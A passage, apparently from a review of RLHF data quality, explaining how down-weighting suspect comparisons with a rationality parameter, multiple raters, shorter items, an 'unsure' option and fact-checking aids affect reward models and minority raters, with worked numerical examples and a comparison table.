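*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to comparisons that are likely to be biased. The rationality in the title is a number that measures how closely choices follow differences in reward. Writing it as $k$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

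$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(k\,(r_A - r_B)\right)$$

Ordinary training sets $k$ to 1 for every comparison. Lowering $k$ for one comparison makes that choice count as weaker evidence about the rewards. $k$ plays the same role as Xing's attention multiplier, except that someone sets $k$ before training.

Suppose raters compare long and short answers 200 times. They choose the long answer in 70% of the 100 comparisons that look biased and in 40% of the other 100. If the reward model learns one margin for all 200, it scores the long answer 0.20 higher. Setting $k$ to 0.25 for the comparisons that look biased changes the margin to −0.19, so the short answer ranks higher. Using only the other 100 comparisons would give a margin of −0.41.

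The correction needs some comparisons that don't look biased. If the laboratory set $k$ to 0.25 for all 200, the fitted margin would rise from 0.20 to 0.80, because under the formula only a large difference in reward could produce a 55% majority among unreliable raters. Counting each comparison as a quarter of a vote instead would leave the margin at 0.20.

Whoever sets $k$ also decides what counts as bias. A rater who chooses a longer answer may have mistaken length for quality or may have wanted the extra detail, and the label doesn't show which. Some PRISM participants asked for more detail, and a rule that penalises length would discount their ratings. A language model could be used to look for signs of bias, but the model judges in PRIMEAPE favoured longer answers even more than people did.

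A lower weight is easier to justify when evidence other than the rater's choice suggests that she made a mistake. If she marks a response as accurate and a source shows that it contains a false claim, the laboratory can discount her label without objecting to her taste. There may be no such evidence for judgments of tone, politeness or political balance. A laboratory that gives less weight to these judgments should publish its rule and report which groups of raters lose influence.

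### Changing the task

A laboratory can also change the task so that raters have less reason to judge carelessly. The table compares these changes with corrections made after labelling.

| Remedy | Unevenness it can reduce | Risk to minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Filter users by estimated attentiveness | Random clicking by particular users | High if the dissenters share a taste |
| Use response times | Unknown strength of preference | Strong views gain influence, but so do hasty choices |
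| Give suspect comparisons less weight | A shared bias that someone can identify | High if the rule treats a taste as a bias |
| Ask more raters about each pair | Random mistakes | High with a majority vote, lower if training uses the split |
| Shorten the items | Skimming | Low, but raters may miss how the parts fit together |
| Offer "cannot judge" | Forced guesses | Raises it if some groups use the option more often |
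| Help raters check facts | Errors that take effort to find | Low for settled facts, higher if the sources are one-sided |

The same experiments that gave a disappointing result for response times support using several raters. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked MultiPref's comparisons by how much the four raters agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the baseline on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking raters how strong their preference was raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

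This shows that agreement among raters is useful once a laboratory has paid for several labels per pair, but not that four labels on one pair are more useful than single labels on four pairs. Ranking by agreement also gives unanimous choices the largest margins, even when all four raters missed the same error.

The evidence for shorter items is less direct. Raters in several of the reading studies paid less attention to the ends of responses, so they should skip less when responses are shorter. The extreme case is checking each sentence in isolation, but at the pace of Jain's crowdworkers, checking two 20-sentence answers this way would take more than an hour and a half. A laboratory could instead ask raters to check only the few claims that decide which answer is better, though it would first have to find those claims.

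Studies have let people decline to judge, but they haven't measured how this affects a reward model. Lopez-Cardona's participants could skip unfamiliar prompts, and Tamber's team dropped confirmed "unsure" labels. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair in which the more fluent answer has a hidden error. Twenty find the error and choose the other answer. Of the 80 who miss it, 56 choose the fluent answer and 24 choose the other, so the flawed answer wins by 56 to 44. If half of the 56 and half of the 24 had said they couldn't judge, the flawed answer would have lost by 28 to 32.

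An "unsure" option works only if raters know that they are unsure. Confident prose can hide an error from raters who feel certain and so have no reason to choose the option. Others may choose it to get through long pairs quickly, especially if the pay is the same. The laboratory should therefore keep the "unsure" answers and check whether they cluster on long texts or among particular raters.

Help with fact-checking is useful for raters who miss errors without realizing it. Jain's experiments suggest that it should show evidence without a verdict. This makes errors easier to find but leaves raters to decide how much each error should count against an answer. Such help does little for raters who disagree about tone or length.
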